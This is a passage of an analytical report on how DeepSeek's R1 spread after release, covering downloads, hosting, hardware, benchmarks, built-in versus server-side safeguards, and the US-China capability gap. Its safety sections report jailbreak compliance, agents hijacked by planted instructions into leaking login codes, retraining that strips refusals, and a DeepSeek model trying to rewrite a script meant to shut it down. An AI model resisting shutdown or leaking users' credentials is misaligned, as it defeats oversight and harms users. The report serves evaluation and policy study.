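R1 was the most popular open-weight model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, with 10.9 million downloads by 17 September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Later that month NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reported that total downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

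These figures count file requests, which could differ greatly from the number of people or working installations. A company that keeps starting new machines may download the same model hundreds of times, while a cloud provider may serve thousands of customers from one download. Hardware also limits how many installations were possible. Nvidia's standard setup for the full R1 uses 16 H100s, so 10.9 million separate installations would take about 174 million chips, nearly 900 times as many as xAI had in its cluster. Most of the downloads must have been repeats, experiments or files that nobody ran, and the count may also include the small distilled models.

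The number of models derived from a published one is better evidence of use, because developers have to load and retrain the weights to make them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, that since January 2025 developers have uploaded more models derived from Alibaba's and DeepSeek's than from those of the major American and European companies. In September 2025, 63% of new derived models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models.

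R1 accounts for only part of this. Alibaba had been publishing its Qwen models well before January 2025, and in September 2025 they overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on the site. Meinhardt and colleagues add that no single source is complete, because anyone with a suitable machine can run an open model without telling anyone.

### Hosting by American companies

Organisations could use the full R1 without downloading it. Microsoft added the model to its Azure cloud on 29 January 2025, nine days after the release, according to *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, followed a day later. By March thousands of its customers had deployed R1 models, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*. AWS then began to offer a version that customers could use without managing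 any servers.

These hosts supplied much of what Taboga says a file of weights lacks, including chips, security and a contract. They also kept customers' data away from DeepSeek. Amazon, for example, does not pass questions or answers on to the developers of the models it hosts. Microsoft banned its employees from using DeepSeek in 2025, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Yet in June of that year it added the updated R1 to its catalogue, as Moneypenny announced in *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* (2025).

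DeepSeek's shortage of chips did not matter to these customers, because American companies ran the model on chips that export rules had never barred them from buying. But customers who rent the model, unlike those who download it, depend on a provider that can set conditions or withdraw it. Microsoft filters content by default, though customers can switch this off. Amazon launched its managed version in only three regions, all in the United States, and will retire R1 on 30 March 2027, according to its *DeepSeek-R1* page.

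### How much memory R1 needs

A chip can calculate quickly only with weights that are in its own memory. R1 has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek published most of them as 8-bit numbers, which take one byte each, so they fill about 671 gigabytes. The actual download is slightly larger, at about 689 gigabytes according to Nvidia's instructions for testing R1. A standard AI server holds eight chips, which gives it 640 gigabytes of memory if they are H100s or H800s with 80 gigabytes each. That is too little for the weights alone, and the server also needs memory for the text it is working on. Both Nvidia's instructions and DeepSeek's therefore use two servers with 16 chips in all.

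A single server with eight Nvidia H100s cannot hold R1, but one with eight H200s or H20s can, because those chips have more memory. Eight of the newer H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, and eight H20s, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, have 768.

R1's mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion weights for each token, but all of the model's weights have to be kept in memory because the next token may need different experts. The design makes R1 fast for its size, though the model is still too big for an ordinary computer to run at a useful speed.

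Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. At half a byte per weight, R1 takes about 336 gigabytes and fits easily on one eight-chip server. At the same precision, the distilled model with 32 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card, while the one with 7 billion takes 3.5 gigabytes and fits on many laptops. Gomes notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where a cloud provider could not monitor them.

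### What the distilled models kept

The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* show how much ability is lost with this saving. They are percentages except for the Codeforces ratings, and the memory column assumes half a byte per weight. GPT-4o is included for comparison.

| Model | Memory (GB) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion weights | 336 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2,029 |
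| Llama-based, 70 billion | 35 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1,633 |
| Qwen-based, 32 billion | 16 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,691 |
| Qwen-based, 14 billion | 7 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1,481 |
| Llama-based, 8 billion | 4 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1,205 |
| Qwen-based, 7 billion | 3.5 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| Qwen-based, 1.5 billion | 0.75 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
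| GPT-4o | not public | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

The version with 32 billion weights is about a twentieth of R1's size and keeps most of its ability. It scores 7 points lower than R1 on AIME and about 9 points lower on both science questions and programming problems. But in competitive programming, its rating is 338 points lower on a chess-style scale, which means it would win about one contest in eight against R1.

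The smaller versions kept more of R1's ability in mathematics than in other areas. The smallest would fit on a phone and beats GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but it solves only half as many programming problems as GPT-4o. It scores 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A small model can apparently learn to work through a calculation carefully, but it has less room for knowledge.

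DeepSeek tested the distilled models only on problems with definite answers, so these scores don't measure how well the models write or how many facts they get right. It published them with two bytes per weight, and a copy compressed to half a byte per weight would probably do slightly worse than the scores in the table.

Someone with cheap hardware can also get better answers by running a model for longer. When DeepSeek had the 32-billion version answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 83.3%, above the 79.8% that R1 gets with a single attempt but below the 86.7% it reaches with voting. This takes 64 times the computing, so it suits a person with one hard problem much better than a company with thousands of customers.

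Two of these small models started from Meta's Llama, so a Chinese release that anyone could download, including Americans, was built partly on an American one. Llama was useful but hardly essential, since the Qwen-based version with 32 billion weights beats the Llama-based one with 70 billion on AIME and Codeforces and trails it clearly only on science questions.

DeepSeek may have used Llama for the largest size because of licensing. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba limited the Qwen 2.5 versions with 3 billion and 72 billion weights to research, and DeepSeek used neither.

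### The method as a separate channel

DeepSeek's paper also helped developers who never used the weights. It described the training that had worked and two approaches that had failed: grading every step of the reasoning instead of the final answer, and searching through possible answers the way game-playing programs search through moves. A laboratory with little computing power to spare would probably now try these two last, though DeepSeek does not claim that either is hopeless.

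DeepSeek repeated R1-Zero's training on two of Alibaba's models, which gives an idea of what other developers could expect:

- The Qwen model with 32 billion weights that reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 came close to the 50.0% of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size.
- Qwen2-Math-7B, with 7 billion weights, reached 22.3% after about 10,000 steps. The version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9%. On the 2025 competition the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

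DeepSeek chose the smaller model because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It could not have learned from the OpenAI model's answers on the web, so the improvement must have come from the training.

The method also failed in DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 and 16 billion weights. The models did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek concludes that the method needs a large model. But it worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which is no larger than the smaller model that failed, so good prior training in mathematics seems to matter at least as much as size.

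Outside laboratories have also tried the recipe. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that their attempts suggest it works without help from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Both statements are informed impressions, and they fit the results DeepSeek got with Alibaba's models.

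Chip controls restrict the use of R1's training method more than the use of its weights. The method requires a strong starting model and enough chips for thousands of training steps. Developers can start from a published model such as Qwen, but they still have to find the chips. Most small developers were better off training a model on R1's answers than using R1's method, as DeepSeek's comparison of the two on the larger Qwen model had shown.

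### Where people use DeepSeek's models

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek is strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and that its use is growing fast in Africa. The market shares below are Microsoft's estimates, as Euronews (2026) and ClickOrlando reported them. The last column is partly inferred.

| Users | Evidence | Likely form of access |
|---|---|---|
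| China | 89% of the market | App, other hosts and local copies |
| Belarus | 56% of the market | Mostly the app |
| Cuba | 49% of the market | Mostly the app |
| Russia | 43% of the market | Mostly the app |
| Chinese local governments | At least 72 agencies by March 2025 (Meinhardt and colleagues) | Local copies |
| South Africa and other parts of sub-Saharan Africa | Huawei markets DeepSeek with its cloud (Meinhardt and colleagues) | Rented from Huawei |
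| Amazon's cloud customers | Thousands by March 2025 (AWS) | Rented from Amazon |

DeepSeek's national usage shares are weak evidence of how far the weights travelled. In many countries, its popularity coincides with its being the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei, and such chatbots normally run on the provider's servers. In Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, American services face restrictions or people have limited access to foreign technology, so a free but closed Chinese chatbot could have done nearly as well. Belarus and Cuba also use little AI overall, so a large share there may represent few users.

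Microsoft's estimates deserve some caution because the company competes with DeepSeek. In the news report *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, Bright Simons of the Ghanaian think tank IMANI said there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to determine whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa. But he agreed that cost pushes African users towards open models, whether Llama or Chinese ones, and mentioned small African models such as InkubaLM as another choice.

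China's local governments are an example of how agencies can adapt the model without sending their files to anyone. DeepSeek has no cloud business of its own, so it has reportedly installed its models on public-sector clients' premises. According to Chinese state media, local data offices and technical partners then retrained them.

Few other governments have the machines to run the full model. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had centres offering AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A ministry in a country without them can buy its own servers, send its data abroad or make do with a small version. R1 works best in Chinese and English and may reply in English to a question in another language, so the Swahili or Hausa services that Quansah hoped for would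 need further training.

Better usage data exists for programmers, many of whom send requests through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes them on to hundreds of models. DeepSeek's V3.1, a successor to the model R1 was built on, received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks. That was about 25% more than the American open model the US government used for comparison, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

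Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Over the same period, the share going to closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23%, although their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold. OpenRouter makes it easy to change models, so its customers are probably more willing than most to try a cheap one. Some companies have switched completely. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

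### Whether a lack of chips limited use

Nvidia's published speed for R1 gives a rough idea of how many chips a whole country would need to run it. *DeepSeek-R1 Now Live With NVIDIA NIM* (Pounds) reports that a server with eight H200s can produce up to 3,872 tokens a second, or about 335 million a day. If 10 million people each asked ten questions a day and each answer took 1,000 tokens, they would need 100 billion tokens a day, the output of about 300 servers with 2,400 chips in total. Demand peaks during the day and Nvidia's figure is a best case, so a real service might need three times as many. Even 7,200 chips would be only about a seventh of the 50,000 or so H100s that the cancelled Framework would have allowed most countries over three years.

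Harder questions would require more chips. On competition mathematics problems from 2024, R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, about twelve times as many tokens as GPT-4o wrote in its whole answer. If every question took that many, the same 10 million people would need about 21,000 chips at Nvidia's best speed and 63,000 with the allowance for peaks, which is more than the cap. A limit on chips would therefore have barely restricted R1's use as an everyday assistant, but it could have restricted mass use for research or programming.

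Better software and newer chips have since made R1 easier to serve. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports that each H200 handled 982 tokens a second in tests from December 2025 to May 2026. That is about twice Nvidia's original per-chip figure, though the test conditions probably differed. The chip's generation makes a larger difference. In another SemiAnalysis comparison, each chip in Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system, handled 8,552 tokens a second, while each H200 handled 1,302. A Chinese host without Blackwells can still serve R1, but it needs more than six times as many chips to match one that has them.

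Because R1's weights were public, customers had other suppliers when DeepSeek ran short of capacity in February 2025. Microsoft and Amazon had already been offering the model for about a week when DeepSeek stopped customers from adding credit to their accounts. Moonshot's customers may have had less choice in July 2026. Taboga reports that the company paused new subscriptions within days of announcing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Moonshot had announced the model before releasing its weights, so other hosts probably could not yet offer it.

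## What protections travelled with the weights

Microsoft and Amazon could add their own safeguards when they ran R1 for customers, but people who downloaded the weights got only the protections DeepSeek had trained into the model. How much danger the release spread along with capability depends partly on how well those built-in protections worked.

### Refusals in the model and filters around it

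Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it good refusals or rewarding safe answers. This changes the weights, so every copy tends to refuse in the same way. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation of a later Chinese open-weight model, calls such training a model-level safeguard. System-level safeguards are the filters, logs and account bans that a provider applies on its own machines, so they are not in the download.

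DeepSeek describes its own filter in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. After each exchange, a program compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with 11 safety rules, which cover weapons and hacking as well as stock tips and compliance with local law. The service can then withdraw an answer that breaks a rule. DeepSeek published these instructions and recommended that anyone offering R1 as a service set up something similar. A company with a reputation to protect has good reason to follow that advice, unlike someone planning a fraud.

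People who have the weights can also remove the refusals by retraining the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face offers thousands of copies of open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Some owners weaken the protections by accident. In their longer report, Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking retraining damaged a model's safety behaviour and standard tests often missed the damage.

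### DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek added safety details to the *Nature* version of its paper after reviewers commented, according to Scientific American. The paper's main safety test has 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on 28 subjects such as drugs, cybercrime and racial discrimination. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human graders on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then combined the questions with adversarial prompts, which are meant to get round a model's refusals. The figures are percentages of answers.

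| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, adversarial prompts | Refused, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
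| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |

With the filter on DeepSeek's servers, R1 was about as safe as o1 and Claude on plain questions. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers three times as often on plain questions and twenty times as often on adversarial prompts. The released weights therefore lacked almost all of the protection against adversarial prompts.

The American models' scores include the effect of whatever filters their providers use, so the table is a fair comparison of services but can't show whether R1's refusal training is weaker than o1's. The comparison with V3 is more informative because it shares R1's base model. Without the filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to only 36.4% of the adversarial prompts. Something in R1's later training probably made it easier to misuse, though DeepSeek doesn't identify the cause.

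R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, the worst result of any model in the comparison. The filter cut this to 6.6%, so DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles these questions exceptionally well is true only when the filter is used.

On six public safety tests, R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 with the filter and 85.9 without it, against 93.6 for o1. The whole difference comes from HarmBench, where R1's score fell from 89.3 to 35.0. DeepSeek blames this mainly on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which are much less worrying than requests for help with weapons. R1's unfiltered HarmBench score rose to 58.0 when DeepSeek hid the model's chain of reasoning, so some of the objectionable material must have been in the reasoning rather than the final answer. Anyone running the weights can read that reasoning, even if a provider would hide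 it from customers.

R1 had some protection of its own. On a version of the main test translated into 50 languages, R1 alone scored 74.2%, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%. But DeepSeek's safety tables don't cover the six small distilled models, which are the ones most people can run at home.

### Tests by outsiders

The network equipment company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 soon after its release. R1 blocked none of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 26%, according to Fortune (2025). The test shows that R1's protections were weak but not that it had none, because a model that blocked 5% of such prompts would still block none of 50 about one time in 13.

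The main official test came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, covers R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic, it ran the DeepSeek models from their weights instead of using DeepSeek's service, so its results describe the models people downloaded.

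Under a common jailbreaking technique, the updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST calls the update the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 presumably did no better.

CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. Attackers can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. The original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. CAISI ran all these attacks in simulation.

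Refusals mainly protect other people from the user. Resistance to hijacking matters even to users who mean no harm, because it protects them from outsiders. A company that runs R1 on its own servers keeps its files away from DeepSeek, but an R1 agent with access to those files could still leak them after reading a malicious email.

NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The comparison also favours the closed American models, because CAISI could test them only through a provider's service, where filters may have helped. But DeepSeek had an incentive to make R1 look safe, and its own result of 85.9% is not far from CAISI's 94%. The finding that R1's built-in refusals were easy to overcome is therefore solid, though the size of the gap with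 American models is less certain.

Open-weight models can refuse more malicious requests than R1 does. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open-weight, and if the American models' 8% compliance rate is an average over all four, it complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. In 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, with or without adversarial prompts. However, it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an attack on software without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get round its safeguards, however well they resist prompts.

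Some of the training that did travel with the weights served the Chinese government more than users. On one set of questions, V3.1 repeated misleading official Chinese narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. CAISI ran V3.1 without DeepSeek's filters, so this tendency must come from the weights.

### Amodei on bioweapons information

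Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people can't easily find through Google or in textbooks. In an interview that Schneider (2025) published in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February, Amodei said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other that Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

Anthropic published almost nothing about this test. The interview doesn't include the test questions, the scores or a list of the other models, and Amodei doesn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic tested or whether it ran the weights itself or used DeepSeek's service. Neither company answered requests for comment, according to All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance*. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek. His remark is consistent with the other findings about refusals, but nobody outside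 Anthropic can check it.

"No blocks" also doesn't mean that the answers would have helped someone build a weapon. Amodei himself told ChinaTalk that he didn't think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might be later that year or the next. He also called the security difference between open and closed models overblown for some purposes, because the model's power matters most. A weak model with no refusals may be less dangerous than a strong one with good refusals.

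### Evidence of actual harm

All these tests measure what R1 would write or do in a laboratory. Showing that its release caused harm would require a case in which someone used R1, got help that other available tools would not have given, and then acted on it. None of the findings above includes such a case. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. Their statement covers only R1's first six months and leaves out smaller harms such as fraud.

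Such harm would also be hard to detect, because private use of R1 leaves no record with a provider. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that R1 did no harm.

The release of R1 in January 2025 clearly spread a model that was easy to misuse, but there is no good evidence that it created a serious new danger. People could already download capable models from Meta and Alibaba and remove their refusals. R1 was much better than those models at reasoning and programming, so it could most plausibly have made a difference in cyberattacks. But even DeepSeek's newer V3.1 solved only 40% of the exercises in Cybench, a test of hacking skills, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

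That conclusion doesn't extend to more capable models. In 2026, British and American agencies tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. According to TechInformed, they concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself once someone directed it and gave it initial access. Missing filters are a much bigger problem in a model that can do this than they were in R1.

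Filters can also limit what a model does on its own initiative. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports on tests that DeepSeek commissioned but could not veto. The provider's filters reduced the rate at which the model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down from 40% to 12%, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A week after that assessment, DeepSeek announced that it would test models without filters before publishing their weights.

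### What open weights offer defenders

Supporters of open weights reply that publication also makes a model easier to examine. CAISI could test R1 on its own machines, without DeepSeek's cooperation or filters. Outsiders usually can't do this with closed models, which is why DeepSeek's table has no unfiltered scores for o1 or Claude. Tunstall, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that it becomes very hard to judge whether AI systems pose risks when developers share little about how they make them.

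This is a real advantage, but the scrutiny of R1 came late. DeepSeek's safety results and CAISI's evaluation appeared about eight months after the release, when people had already downloaded the model millions of times. Users could take the results as a warning and developers could use them to improve the next model, but publishing them could not fix existing copies. Developers can also test for misuse before they publish weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It trained a version to perform malicious tasks and concluded that this version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

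Privacy is a stronger argument for many ordinary users, such as a hospital or law firm that doesn't want to send confidential files to China. Security teams can also use an open model to examine their own systems without revealing the weaknesses to a provider. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy includes such defensive uses among the benefits the company weighs against misuse.

Other developers can also add protections that DeepSeek left out. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 to make DeepSeek-R1-Safe. According to TechRepublic, Huawei says this version blocks nearly all common threats. A business that wants a safer chatbot can choose it, but the original R1 is still available to anyone.

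## Whether the gap with American models held

In January 2025, people who thought the chip controls had failed expected Chinese developers to stay close behind the American leaders or catch up. Amodei and other supporters of the controls expected Chinese developers to fall back once training took far more chips than they could get. Both predictions can now be compared with nearly two years of measurements, though the United States changed its chip rules several times in that period.

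### How trackers measure the gap

The usual measure of the gap is the time between equal scores. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. By this method R1, released on 20 January 2025, was 130 days behind. That puts the earlier date at 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model.

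The lag is shortest on the day of release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a stronger open model.

A short lag can also coincide with a large gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 51 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

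Trackers can measure only the models that developers make available. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. On an Epoch AI index, o3 scores 147 and the May 2025 update of R1 scores 142. The version of o3 that OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released, but the American lead in January 2025 was probably larger than a comparison of available products suggested. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within a few days, and it ranked first on the Intelligence Index. Taboga mentions speculation that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve to respond to rivals' announcements, though no public evidence confirms it.

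List prices are a poor guide to the gap because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index tests, roughly twice the median. Its list price was about half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Taboga reports that running all the tests with Kimi K3 cost only 29% less.

These trackers also compare open models with closed ones, which is slightly different from comparing China with the United States, because a Chinese company could keep a better model closed. In April 2026, at least, this distinction made little difference. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max a score of 150 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released the same day, a score of 152.

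### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek lost the position R1 had given it. In September 2025 NIST reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1. It also found that one American model did comparable work for 35% less on average. Two months later, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot had the most capable Chinese model.

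DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). How far it trailed American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's published results put V4 level with American models that were about two months old, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved.

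| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

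V4 nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the first three tests, which are public, and beats it in mathematics. It scores far lower on the last three, which DeepSeek's report left out. CAISI keeps PortBench private and used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen, so developers could hardly have trained for either. CAISI also chose its tests before it had the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running V4 properly.

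To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from the marking of school examinations. The method estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task, so that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

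CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap depends partly on how it weights its tests. It gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, although few people need a model for hacking or abstract puzzles. A student using DeepSeek's V4 for mathematics would hardly notice that it was behind. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at three to six months, which is longer than its published scores implied.

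### Kimi K3 and the newest estimates

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives it 57 on the Intelligence Index, which put it third. It did even better on a private test of office work, in which models go through thousands of files and produce spreadsheets or presentations. K3 scored 1,543 on a chess-style rating and Fable 5 scored 1,574, so K3 would win about 46 in 100 contests against Fable 5. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

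K3 was much weaker at hacking than the top American models. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall in joint British and American tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete attack.

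In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was still only level with closed models from half a year earlier. GLM-5.3 could nevertheless do harm. In an experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

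On broader measures, the lag has stayed at a few months. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a slight widening, but it may be noise. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, while the range of plausible scores for GPT-5 alone spans 12 points, from 146 to 158.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on how long a person would need to do the tasks that models can finish. It also finds that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in less than a year, but similar extrapolations have already failed. Dborin's *Prediction* (June 2026) extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin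 doubted this because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a related index.

| Date | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 at release | 130 days | Raschka |
| October 2025 | Best open models, average | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| January–May 2026 | Best open models, average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
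| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | NIST |
| Summer 2026 | Kimi K3 at release of its weights | 95 days | Raschka |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6–7 months | Barry |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

This evidence doesn't show the gap widening to a year or more, or closing for good. The gap in Intelligence Index points has changed more than the lag in days. K3 was 3 points behind Fable 5 in July, while K3.1 Pro is 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the index, so the two differences may not be strictly comparable. Still, if the best models are improving faster, the same three-month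 lag means a larger difference in ability.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against fitting a single trend line to the whole period, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. It divides the period into eras of early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, an American laboratory jumps ahead, and then others work out what it did. By the paper's measurements, the time open models took to catch up with an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. Three eras give only two comparisons, but the pattern supports the suspicion that every new method gives companies with fewer chips another chance to catch up.

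### How the chip rules changed

The Commerce Department tightened the rules after R1 and then loosened them. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20. In May it announced that it would withdraw the Framework for AI Diffusion, which would have capped chip exports to most other countries, including those where Chinese companies rent computing power. That summer it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, while the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it.

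The larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25%. In January 2026, BIS changed its licensing policy to match. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100. Its processing score is about 15,800, more than three times the limit that had been in force since October 2023. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred.

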